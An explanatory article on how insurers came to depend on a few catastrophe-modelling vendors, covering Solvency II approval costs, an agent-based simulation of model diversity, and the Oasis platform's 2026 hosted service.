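The 2015 white paper *Systemic Risk of Modelling in Insurance*, by the Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party, explains how insurers came to rely on a few specialist modelling firms. Building a good model is expensive but selling another copy costs little, so a few firms came to dominate, and insurers had less reason to keep their own expertise. The paper argues that regulation added to the problem. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer can set its minimum capital with its own model if the regulator approves it. The insurer must document the model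 in detail and use it in its main decisions, which discourages it from relying on a second one. The paper proposes a scorecard that firms and regulators could use to track their dependence on models.

The white paper is mainly an argument by experienced people, with an acknowledged bias towards London catastrophe modelling. Firmer evidence comes from Bermuda, a reinsurance centre. Cundy reports in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* that data from the island's regulator showed almost all firms relied on models from two vendors, AIR and RMS, and a good proportion used only one of them.

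The study in Cundy's headline tried to estimate what this costs. Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and Doyne Farmer built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors make their own decisions. It included insurers, reinsurers and customers, with capital from shareholders and catastrophe bonds, which pay investors interest but can lose them their money if a specified disaster happens. The researchers ran the simulation hundreds of times, giving the insurers access to one to four different views of catastrophe risk.

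With four models available instead of one, uninsured risk halved, the capital available to insurers and reinsurers rose by 50%, and 20% more insurance firms survived. Heinrich said limited computing time kept them from testing more than four.

These effects are large, but real insurers would probably gain less. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the white paper points out that models fitted to the same historical data tend to share their errors. Four hurricane models built on the same storm records may therefore provide less information than four independent ones. The white paper gives an example from computing, where independent teams wrote programs to the same specification and still made similar errors in the same places.

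Taylor's proposal to combine models would not fix this by itself either. Averaging can improve each insurer's estimate, but if every insurer averages the same three models with the same weights, the whole market again relies on a single view of the risk. The market becomes more stable only if firms' views differ, which means some firms will be using a worse model than their competitors.

Whitaker told Cundy that reliance on one model had, if anything, grown over the previous decade, and he blamed the cost of getting several models approved under Solvency II. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, disagreed, saying the approval conditions protect policyholders. It agreed that a wider range of models was valuable but said supervisors should also consider their quality, a milder form of the earlier concern about "misuse". The Bermuda figures show how concentrated the market was, but not whether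 approval costs were the cause.

### Oasis in 2026

Oasis has continued for more than a decade after Taylor's time as its technical director. According to CORDIS, an EU project set out to combine it with climate services. In 2019 Oasis joined the Lloyd's accelerator programme, where it released a common format for model results. EIOPA told Cundy that it was exploring using models available on Oasis in its future calibrations.

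In February 2026 Oasis announced a hosted service, which lets insurers run models over the internet without maintaining the software themselves. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Oasis launches industry-owned not-for-profit cat modelling SaaS platform*, writes that it gives access to "over 300 Oasis model providers". This must be a mistake, because in the same article Whitaker, who chairs the new company, describes a plan to reach more than 300 perils from up to 20 providers, and CIR's *Oasis rolls out not-for-profit cat modelling service* puts the target at more than 300 models. Whitaker also says the commercial launch was in the third quarter of 2025, so some customers may have had the service before the announcement.

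The original problem remains. Sibylle Steimen, who chairs the Oasis board, said that recent mergers had significantly reduced insurers' choice of model suppliers. Oasis presents its industry ownership as protection against a takeover. It is also working with one of the big vendors, Moody's, which bought RMS in 2021 and is connecting the hosted service to its own modelling platform.
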